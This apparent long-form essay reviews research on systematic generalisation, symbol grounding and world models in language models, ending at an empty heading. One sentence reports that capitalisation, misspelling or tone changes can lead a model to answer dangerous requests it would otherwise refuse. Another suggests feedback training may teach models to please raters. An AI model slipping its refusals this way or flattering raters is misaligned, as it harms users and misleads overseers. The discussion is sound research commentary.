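Lake and Baroni had suggested that a network might discover general rules if it had to learn many small languages with similar rules. Six years later, they tested this idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). They used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, tiny by current standards, and no added machinery for symbols. They trained it on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, a few worked examples, and new instructions to carry out. Word meanings changed between episodes, so the network could only do well by working out the meanings from the examples and combining them.

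The researchers gave people and the network the same test, in which nonsense words stand for coloured circles. "Dax" is a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" makes the circle before it appear three times, so "dax fep" is red red red, and "kiki" swaps the circles on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. After seeing 14 examples, the 25 people answered new instructions correctly 80.7% of the time. The network was correct 82.4% of the time when it sampled its answers, and every time when it gave its top choice. These results come from the most systematic of ten training runs. The network's sampled score is close to the human one partly because the researchers mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them.

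The SCAN results are cleaner evidence because that training used no human answers. An ordinarily trained transformer failed on 99.27% of the "jump" combinations, while the same type of transformer failed on 0.22% after training on episodes in which words kept swapping meanings. On this test, at least, the limit came from the training rather than the architecture.

However, the same network got every one of the longer sequences wrong, where the recurrent networks of 2017 had scored 20.8%. Lake and Baroni explain that a network trained this way does well when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the individual words and combinations are new, but that meta-learning alone won't make it generalize to unfamiliar kinds of episodes. So the network is still limited to Marcus's training space, but that space is now much larger because it consists of tasks instead of examples. It is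 harder to say whether it can grow to cover everything people do with rules, and experiments on a network of this size can't settle the question.

### Looking for variables inside language models

A large language model gets similar practice from its training text, which is full of lists, patterns, tables and code that establish a rule and then follow it. Researchers can examine the model's internal computations to see how it continues a pattern.

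Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on a task that Marcus made famous. In 1999 he showed that seven-month-old infants can pick up a pattern such as ABA from a couple of minutes of made-up syllables. In the model's version, each prompt contained two complete examples and a third for it to finish. For instance, after "cup tree cup" and "sky pen sky", the correct way to finish "dog lamp" is "dog". The researchers drew the words at random, so knowing which words usually occur together was no help, and the model got 95% right.

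They then traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, which are parts of a transformer that select earlier positions in the text and bring information from them to the current one.

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, replace a word by its role. In "cup tree cup", the third word gets marked as a repeat of the first, whatever the word is.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, continue the sequence of roles and predict which role comes next.
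- Retrieval heads, in the late layers, look up the word that fills the predicted role in the current example and output it.

Programmers call the last step dereferencing, which means using a variable to fetch its value. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the whole mechanism as a learned form of variable binding.

To check that the heads do what these names suggest, Yang and colleagues transplanted activity from one text to another. "Cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup" end in the same word, but it repeats the first word in one text and the second word in the other. Moving a head's activity from the second text into the first should make the model finish the next example by the ABB rule if the head carries the word's role, and should change nothing if it carries only the word itself. The model switched to the ABB rule. When the researchers disabled the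 heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, whereas they had to disable almost all the heads in a comparison set to get the same result. The transplants used only 20 prompts for each analysis, and the task tests a very simple rule.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) provide further evidence in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a transformer on short programs with lines such as "a = 5" and "b = a" to give the value of a variable up to four steps down the chain. The network first guessed numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chain, using its internal state as a memory with addresses, although nobody had built variables into it. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports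 three heads in the first layer of a separate model that behave like the symbol abstraction heads in Llama.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) looked at a wide range of networks and found that a known scheme for storing symbols as numbers describes their internal states well, after a linear transformation. In this scheme, the tensor product representation, every role and every filler is a list of numbers, and the network stores a structure as a sum of products:

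T = (dogs ⊗ chaser) + (cats ⊗ chased)

The sign ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. If the two role lists are suitably different, multiplying T by "chaser" gives back "dogs". "Cats chase dogs" pairs the same four lists differently, which satisfies Hummel and Heaton's requirement that the parts stay the same.

These findings are evidence against the view that a network needs built-in symbolic machinery to bind variables. They also support Marcus's long-held view that abstract reasoning needs some kind of symbol processing. But both Yang and colleagues and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* stress that the networks implement symbols only approximately. In Llama, the activity that stands for a role still contains traces of the particular word, which a true variable would not. A three-line program would also score 100% on the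 task, compared with Llama's 95%.

### What Lake now thinks

Lake returned to the question in 2025, when he and colleagues argued in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) that networks now show the abilities that once served as the best evidence for symbols in the human mind: combining ideas, producing new structures and learning quickly. For example, about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text.

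They argue that symbols still have a role at Marr's computational level, which describes the problem a system solves. Language, mathematics and code are symbolic systems that define problems people and networks must solve. Networks solve these problems approximately, by non-symbolic means. People may do the same, since they, like networks, judge an argument's logic less reliably when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. However, networks have shown these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, and networks trained on as much language as a child hears are not yet very good with symbols.

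Griffiths and colleagues also describe failures that seem unsystematic. A change in capitalization, a misspelling or a different tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. The circuits researchers have found inside models often stop working after a small change in sentence structure. Claude Opus 5's uneven results on Guanghan Ning's private puzzle games suggest that the problem persisted into the summer of 2026.

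### When the rule is known and the puzzle is long

A network that follows a rule approximately should have the most trouble when it must apply the rule many times without a mistake. Researchers at Apple set up such a case in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The rule for moving n disks is short: move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

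The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to zero as the puzzles grew. Near the collapse, they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzles in the prompt hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the largest towers need more moves than the models had room to write out. When he asked instead for a program that solves a tower of fifteen disks, the models could write it. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution at the larger sizes, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for not finding one.

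The point about the impossible puzzles is simply correct. The one about room explains less, since the models were already failing at around ten disks, whose solution fits easily. A simple calculation accounts for much of the collapse on the tower. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and slips are independent, it gets the whole solution right with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

At p = 0.999 this is about 97% for five disks, 36% for ten, and practically zero for fifteen. A sudden collapse could therefore come from a model that has learned the rule but applies it with a small error rate. Such errors can't fully explain the failures, because one model that managed the 31 moves for five disks failed a river puzzle that needs only 11. The tower was probably more familiar from its training, but familiarity shouldn't matter to someone following a rule.

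Marcus saw the Apple results as confirming what he had said since 1998. He conceded that many people would also go wrong with eight disks, but added that we built computers to do such tasks better than people. Lawsen's result with programs is evidence both for and against Marcus's view. The models could state the rule correctly for any number of disks, which is a real generalisation, but an ordinary program then had to carry it out.

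### Research mathematics

The models in that dispute date from the first half of 2025, and the best evidence of what has changed since comes from mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a problem set from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. The corrections can't account for a rise of this size.

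A long mathematical argument usually fails if one step is wrong, so a system that solves nearly all of these problems must reliably combine rules in arrangements it has not met before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks only fill gaps between memorised examples. The score is weaker evidence that Astra follows rules exactly, because it counts only final answers, and a system that makes mistakes but catches most of them would also score well. The score also doesn't show how far the problems are from the training data. Developers can give a model endless practice in mathematics with answers that a computer can check, and the 2023 experiment showed how far practice at the right kind of task can extend the training space. Lake and Baroni could isolate a single missing word in SCAN because they knew every command the network had seen, but nobody outside OpenAI can run that test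 on Astra.

Marcus still disputes the claim that training a network is enough, but the remedy he proposes is itself a digital program. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that recent models had improved partly because they can write and run ordinary programs, which are the symbolic tools he had been asking for. Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026) that he disagreed with some commentators who called Astra general intelligence.

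## Can a system trained only on text learn what words mean?

A system could follow rules perfectly without understanding what its symbols stand for. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a language model is in this position, and that more text will not help. Their claim is the boldest of the critiques so far because they argue that learning meaning from text alone is impossible in principle, not just that systems have failed to do it to date.

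### Form, conventional meaning and intent

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as ink marks, sounds or the bytes of a text file. The relation M links a form to the communicative intent behind it. Between the two they place conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whenever people use an expression, and they describe the link to it as a second relation:

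C ⊆ E × S

E is the set of expressions and S the set of conventional meanings. Each language has its own C. A listener uses C to find an expression's conventional meaning, then works out the intent from knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker. If someone says "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", the conventional meaning of "Napoleon" is the emperor, but the listener has to work out that the photographer wanted a hand tucked inside the coat.

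Both relations connect language to something outside it. Bender and Koller don't choose between theories of conventional meaning, and require only that one can test a conventional meaning for truth against some model of the world.

### The octopus

In their best-known argument, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

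O handles small talk well, since its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that when A talked about similar-sounding things. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the words. Finally, a bear attacks A, who begs for a way to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O has nothing useful to offer, and A would discover the deception if A survived long enough.

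Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals", and got seven, six, ten and five. They thought no pure language model could do this sum.

That prediction was wrong within weeks, or arguably before the paper appeared. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned only by predicting text, yet after seeing some worked examples it correctly added every pair of two-digit numbers in a test by Brown and colleagues (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The catapult example no longer holds either, because the language models of 2023 often gave plausible answers to questions of this kind, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

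Bender and Koller expected O to fail because people keep having new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that can recombine familiar parts, as the networks trained by Lake and Baroni did, doesn't need to store every reply.

Fluent answers don't bear on the story's second claim, that O could not pick out the coconut if someone put a coconut, a mango and a nail in front of it. A verbal description wouldn't help, since O has never seen what "brown" or "round" refers to either.

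O is also an animal, and the thought experiment doesn't depend on whether its brain is digital, analog or something else. A human who had only the telegraph signals would be just as unable to learn what the words mean. Any limit the thought experiment shows therefore comes from what a learner has had access to.

### The argument and its limits

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem by asking how someone who speaks no Chinese could learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters, so the reader never learns what any of them mean. Harnad thought the problem could be solved by connecting the symbols of a classical AI program to sensory representations supplied by neural networks.

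Bender and Koller's own version for programmers uses the language Java. Suppose we train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of the programs' inputs or outputs, and then ask it to run a program. The meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, and the training data contained neither. In a companion case, the model gets English text and a set of photographs with nothing to link the two, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" to make the point that a model can't do what its training gave it no means of learning.

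The argument comes to this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data consists of expressions alone.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to show what they are related to.
4. So a system trained only on such data cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller's conclusion is only about learning from "form alone". It doesn't apply to a system that also trains on reading-comprehension tests, because these specify how pieces of text are related in meaning. If text comes with grounding data, a system can conceivably learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". Bender and Koller even make an exception for some text, such as Java code on GitHub that includes unit tests. These tests check that a piece of code gives the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept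 that a system could learn from them what Java means, provided that its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

So the limit they describe would apply to any architecture on any hardware, and it would disappear, or at least shrink, if the same machine got different data.

Researchers disagree about even this much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

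### Meaning as a role among other concepts

One reply denies that meaning always depends on something outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning depends mostly on its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to others. They point to terms that have meaning but refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine". Even concrete words are less tied to objects than they seem. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. Nobody has considered all these objects, yet we recognise them as stamps because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery.

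Text contains much information about such relations. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. The movements carry information about gravity because gravity produced them, and text carries information about human concepts for the same reason. They also cite a result from physics showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them. Intuition is therefore an unreliable guide to what a learner can recover from text. This is a good objection to the third premise, which Bender and Koller support mostly with thought experiments.

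Some direct evidence also comes from Abdou and colleagues, who found in 2021 that a model trained on text represented colour words in a pattern much like human colour perception, with words for similar colours close together.

However, a structure of relations can fit more than one world. In a mirror image of our world, where people use "left" for what we call right, they would also say that hearts are on the "left", and all their other sentences would match ours. A learner could get all the relations right and still have no way to tell which world the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something besides coherence must tie ours to the actual world. They exempt words such as "and" and "or", whose role in reasoning may be their whole meaning.

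*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even "and" means nothing when a model produces it, granting for the sake of argument that the model uses the word by the rules of logic. On the conceptual-role view, a word gets its meaning from its role in an individual's reasoning or in guiding action, so anyone using that view to argue that the model's "and" has meaning must show that the model reasons with the word and doesn't merely put it in the right places.

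Piantadosi and Hill claim less than their title suggests. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and concede that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. They think the octopus has some of the meaning of "coconut", much as people had some of the meaning of "water" before they knew about hydrogen and oxygen. Bender and Koller agree that models pick up a useful "reflection" of meaning from text, so part of the dispute is over whether to call this reflection meaning.

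### Luke, Peano and the ants

Another reply is that words need reference, but the speaker does not have to supply it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke has only ever read one sentence about Peano, and it was false, because the proof was Gödel's. Still, his message is a false statement about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not refer to anyone.

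Luke has no experience of Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is true of somebody else. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They take this from externalism, the view of the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam that a word's reference depends largely on its history. One of Putnam's examples is a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her "beech" must already refer to beeches.

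If that is enough for people, it may be enough for a language model. The model's training text has the same history as the sentence Luke read, even if the model has no access to it. Externalists can therefore agree with Bender and Koller that form alone doesn't determine reference, but they add that human speakers often have access only to form too.

The answer then depends on whether a language model belongs to the community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open. A speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as others do, and it is hard to say whether a model has one. But they warn against requiring more of a model than of a small child, who has no clear idea of a speech community.

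Their conclusion contradicts Bender and Koller's less directly than it seems to. In a footnote, they explain that Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world, while their own question is whether the model's words stand in that relation. Words can refer to things without being understood by the system that contains them, as the words in a printed encyclopaedia do. So externalism may show that the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts, but the octopus still couldn't find one.

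### How feedback could connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show how the connection could run through the model itself. They distinguish five things people call grounding. A representation may be linked to a thing in the world, to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed on in conversation, or to a database of facts. They argue that only the link to the world solves Harnad's problem, because the others tie one representation to another. They think Harnad's own solution fails for the same reason, since sensory representations need a connection to the world just as symbols do.

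They then ask what gives any representation its content, and draw two conditions from philosophical theories of the mind. First, the representation must carry information about what it represents, as smoke does about fire. Second, it must have acquired the function of carrying that information through learning or selection, because without such a function it could not be wrong. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so when one fires without an edge present, it misrepresents the scene.

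A language model can meet the first condition indirectly, since people who dealt with the world wrote its training text. Most of us know about enriched uranium only through other people's words, and we can still think about it. The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a task within language, and a model can succeed at it by reproducing a common falsehood. But developers also train models on human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so that a false one counts as a failure.

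The weak point is that raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If they share a misconception, training will favour it, and one might say that the model has acquired the function of pleasing raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that eyes and brains also err systematically and still represent the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the link to the world is the kind of grounding that matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a grounded model understands anything.

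### What can be proved

Bender and Koller argued mostly from imagined cases. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) stated the question about unit tests mathematically. Their learner never sees the value of any expression, but it may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It succeeds if it can represent every expression so that the representations can be used to determine whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context.

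The answer depends on the language. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, check whether each one equals the expression it is trying to represent, and stop at the first that does. It then represents the expression by that string's position in the list. For both "2+2" and "1+3" the search stops at "4", so the learner represents them identically. It has learned which expressions mean the same without any contact with numbers.

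Most languages are not like this. In a program x may be 2 in one place and 7 in another, and "she" changes its reference from one sentence to the next. Merrill and colleagues built a family of very simple programs that test whether

n < M

where n is a number written in the program and M is a fixed value that the learner doesn't know, possibly infinity. The learner may ask whether the test comes out true for any n it likes. Suppose it has tried values up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, and the two possibilities give different answers for n = 5,000. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, there is always a finite M that would have produced the same answers. So no learner can represent these programs correctly for every possible M.

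The proof doesn't rely on any weakness of digital computers. Merrill and colleagues note that the result would hold even if the step that compares representations could be any function, including one no computer can calculate. A person limited to the same questions couldn't settle M either.

The theorem has limited practical force because it requires the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many cases. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can keep halving the range and find what it needs in about twenty questions. Merrill and colleagues also say that their proof doesn't cover natural languages, though they think a similar result likely holds there.

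Merrill's later paper with Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), shows by contrast that a perfect model of text would contain enough information to tell which sentences follow from which, if the writers obeyed certain principles of cooperative conversation. One such principle is to avoid saying what the listener can already infer. A sentence that follows from the previous one will then be rarer than it would otherwise be, and its rarity is a clue that the previous sentence entails it. Together, the two papers make a single answer to Bender and Koller's question seem unlikely, because how much meaning a learner can recover depends on the language, how people use it, and which part of meaning the learner is trying to recover.

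### Othello moves and robot programs

Two experiments examined the inside of networks to find out what they had learned. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. The training data contained only lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, with each move written as the name of a square. It didn't include the rules or any description of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on those games.

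The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time when the network had random weights. The researchers also changed the activity so that, according to the probe, a disc had flipped. The network's predictions mostly shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using this information about the board to choose moves.

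In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard ran a similar test with programs that steer a robot around a small grid, using instructions such as "move" and "turn left". Each training text gave several examples of the grid before and after a program ran, followed by the program. They trained a transformer only to predict the next piece of this text, and it eventually wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks. The training texts left out the states between a program's first instruction and its last, such as which way the robot was facing after each step, but a probe could read these states from the network's activity more accurately as training went on.

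A probe can learn a task by itself, so its accuracy might reflect what the probe learned and not what the network did. To check, Jin and Rinard reassigned the meanings of the instructions and trained new probes to read the robot's states under the altered meanings from the same network activity. If the original probes had been interpreting the instructions themselves, the new ones should have been about as accurate. They were much less accurate, which suggests that the network's activity already contained the original meanings.

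Neither result is quite a counterexample to Bender and Koller. Their Java example excludes inputs and outputs, which Jin and Rinard's training text included. That text resembles the unit tests that Bender and Koller allowed for, but nobody had equipped this network to recognise the examples as examples, which counts against their argument. A list of Othello moves completely determines the board, in a way that text about coconuts doesn't determine the world. The researchers themselves matched the network's activity to a real Othello board, and the same network would work equally well for any other game with the same structure, which is the mirror-world problem again.

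The experiments do refute the stronger view that a network trained to predict symbols learns only which symbols tend to follow which. Both networks learned something about the hidden process that produced the symbols.

### Models that learn from more than text

The systems people use in 2026 no longer fit the description in the second premise. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that since 2023 models have come to handle more kinds of data and are more often part of systems that use tools. Developers train models on images and people's ratings, and let them run the code they write.

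A model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the result sees the inputs and outputs that the Java model lacked. Bender and Koller say that meaning in a programming language consists of nothing more than these, so their argument gives little reason to deny that such a model can learn what programs mean. The model still can't check infinitely many cases, but this limit applies to programmers too.

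Photographs with captions similarly provide the link that was missing from the companion case, and models trained on them can answer questions about what a picture shows, though it is less clear how much this achieves. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people had seen, heard and done. It would learn a great deal about the world's structure, but it would still be predicting recordings, as a language model predicts text. They conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

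Bender and Koller give a reason to doubt that pictures are enough. They report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and that infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by interacting with a person but not by watching a screen. Television gave these children pictures as well as speech, but they lacked someone who attended to the same things and responded to them. Human feedback gives a model a little of this interaction, though a rater who ranks finished answers provides much less of it than a parent who follows a child's gaze. The studies also show only how children learn, and a machine may not need to learn in the same way.

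A model may need only a little grounding data to make use of what it has learned from text. Piantadosi and Hill, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, cite experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which GPT-3 saw a few colour names paired with the codes that computers use for those colours, and could then give roughly the right codes for other names. It also learned direction words such as "left" and "north" from a few small grids made of text characters, and applied them correctly even when the researchers had rotated the grids. The colour result is weaker evidence, because many web pages list colour codes. But if a few examples can establish what a whole set of words refers to, the model had already learned from text how those words are related, and Bender and Koller's octopus might need only a little experience of the island to learn what the islanders' words refer to.

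Bender has not softened her view. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "synthetic text extruding machines". Bender and Koller's 2020 argument alone doesn't justify applying that description to present systems, because it covers only systems trained purely on form. To extend it, Bender would have to show that captions, ratings and program outputs represent too little of what people intend to communicate, which depends on what the data contain and how a model uses them.

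## Can predicting text yield a model of the physical world?

LeCun also thinks text leaves out something essential, but his concern is how the physical world behaves rather than what words refer to. In his 2022 position paper, he wrote that an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems were still far less reliable than people after millions of practice runs in simulators. He thinks the adolescent already has a world model, and so knows without trying that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast.

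He has repeated the argument through several generations of language models. In January 2026, he warned in the *New York Times* that the industry was heading toward a "dead end" (NYU Courant, 2026).

### What people don't write down

LeCun describes what an infant could learn just by watching. When it moves its head, near things shift more than far ones, and the best explanation is that everything it sees has a distance. Once it has a sense of depth, it can pick out objects and notice that near ones hide far ones. From there it can acquire the intuitive physics that Lake and colleagues described. LeCun sees common sense as a collection of models of the world that an animal uses to judge "what is likely, what is plausible, and what is impossible". Much of common sense never appears in text, so he calls that of language models very shallow.

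LeCun has since tried to quantify the difference. In slides for a September 2025 seminar, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, compared with 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text for a language model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he was still making the comparison in July 2026.

These two figures are nearly equal, and bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn. Most of what the eye receives is almost identical to what it received a moment before, while a page of text is already a summary. Children born blind acquire common sense without any of this visual data, though they can touch things and move around. We need experiments, rather than byte counts, to find out how much a model can learn about the physical world from text.

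### Why not predict video instead?

If text lacks this knowledge, the same kind of model could be trained on video, though LeCun thinks that predicting every detail of a video is the wrong objective. A language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but no program could list every possible video frame. Even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with more than 9,800 digits.

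A network could instead predict a single frame, but then it tends to produce a blur. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll one metre left or one metre right, and training penalises the squared distance between the prediction y and the actual position. The average penalty is

½(y + 1)² + ½(y − 1)² = y² + 1

which is smallest at y = 0. The best single prediction is therefore a place where the ball will never be. In a picture, the same averaging smears the ball across both positions.

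The size of the list isn't decisive, because a program can divide a frame into small pieces and predict them one after another. By the chain rule of probability,

P(frame) = P(piece 1) × P(piece 2 | piece 1) × P(piece 3 | pieces 1 and 2) × …

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over sequences, although training may not find the right one. LeCun's better argument is that predicting every detail wastes effort. Much of a video consists of things like leaves moving in the wind, which nobody can predict in detail or needs to. His own design is based on having a network predict a summary that leaves such details out.

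### Planning by predicting consequences

By planning, LeCun means a particular procedure, which engineers have used to control machines since the 1950s. The system has a model f that predicts the next state of the world from the present state s and an action a:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

It also has a cost function C that measures how bad a state is. Before acting, it searches for the sequence of actions that makes the total cost C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … of the predicted states as small as possible. A driver does the same when they imagine skidding on a bend and brake before reaching it.

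In 2022 LeCun wrote that language models couldn't search for good actions in this way, and that giving them a new goal was "essentially impossible". The remark about goals hasn't held up, since people now routinely give models goals in plain words. Reasoning models also try out alternatives in their chains of thought, and GPT-6 Astra wrote down ordered plans while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. LeCun could point out that nothing in the architecture makes a model predict the consequences of a plan before acting on it, but a model could still learn to do this in its chain of thought.

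### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models came after the 2022 paper. These models are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and base each on those before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

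P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

In posts collected on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs are bound to go wrong"), LeCun says training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. In his 2025 slides, he calls it "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The table shows the result for e = 0.01, first without error correction and then for a system that corrects 99% of its errors, leaving an uncorrected error in only one step in 10,000.

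| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99% of errors repaired | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun states the independence assumption on his slide, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that this is a strong assumption. But errors are independent in both rows of the table, and the assumption that fails is that no error can be repaired.

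Repair at this rate only postpones the decline, because at 100,000 steps the chance of success is back to about 0.005%. The picture changes if the system can also go back to errors it missed at first. Miranda suggests treating it as always being in one of two states, on track or off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, its chance of being on track after many steps settles at

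r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 91% regardless of the task's length. Miranda proposes this as a hypothesis to test on real systems and reports no results yet.

The formula also assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If only those tokens could be wrong, each still with a 1% chance of error, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 40% of the time. The success rate would still fall exponentially with length unless the number of these tokens grew more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model together.

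Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, was almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history, the models made more new mistakes, so the formula overestimates these models' accuracy. Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

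The Tower of Hanoi, on which the reasoning models of early 2025 collapsed, shows how far repair can go. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and wrong answers all agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

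1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, so the whole solution succeeds about 99% of the time. This works only if repeated attempts don't usually fail in the same way. The researchers themselves also divided the task into moves, which is much harder to do for a task without a known procedure.

In any process with many steps, such as a person doing a long sum, the chance of making an error somewhere grows with the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues point out that ordinary computers lose and flip bits all the time, but that error correction lets us treat them as if they didn't.

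### METR's time horizons

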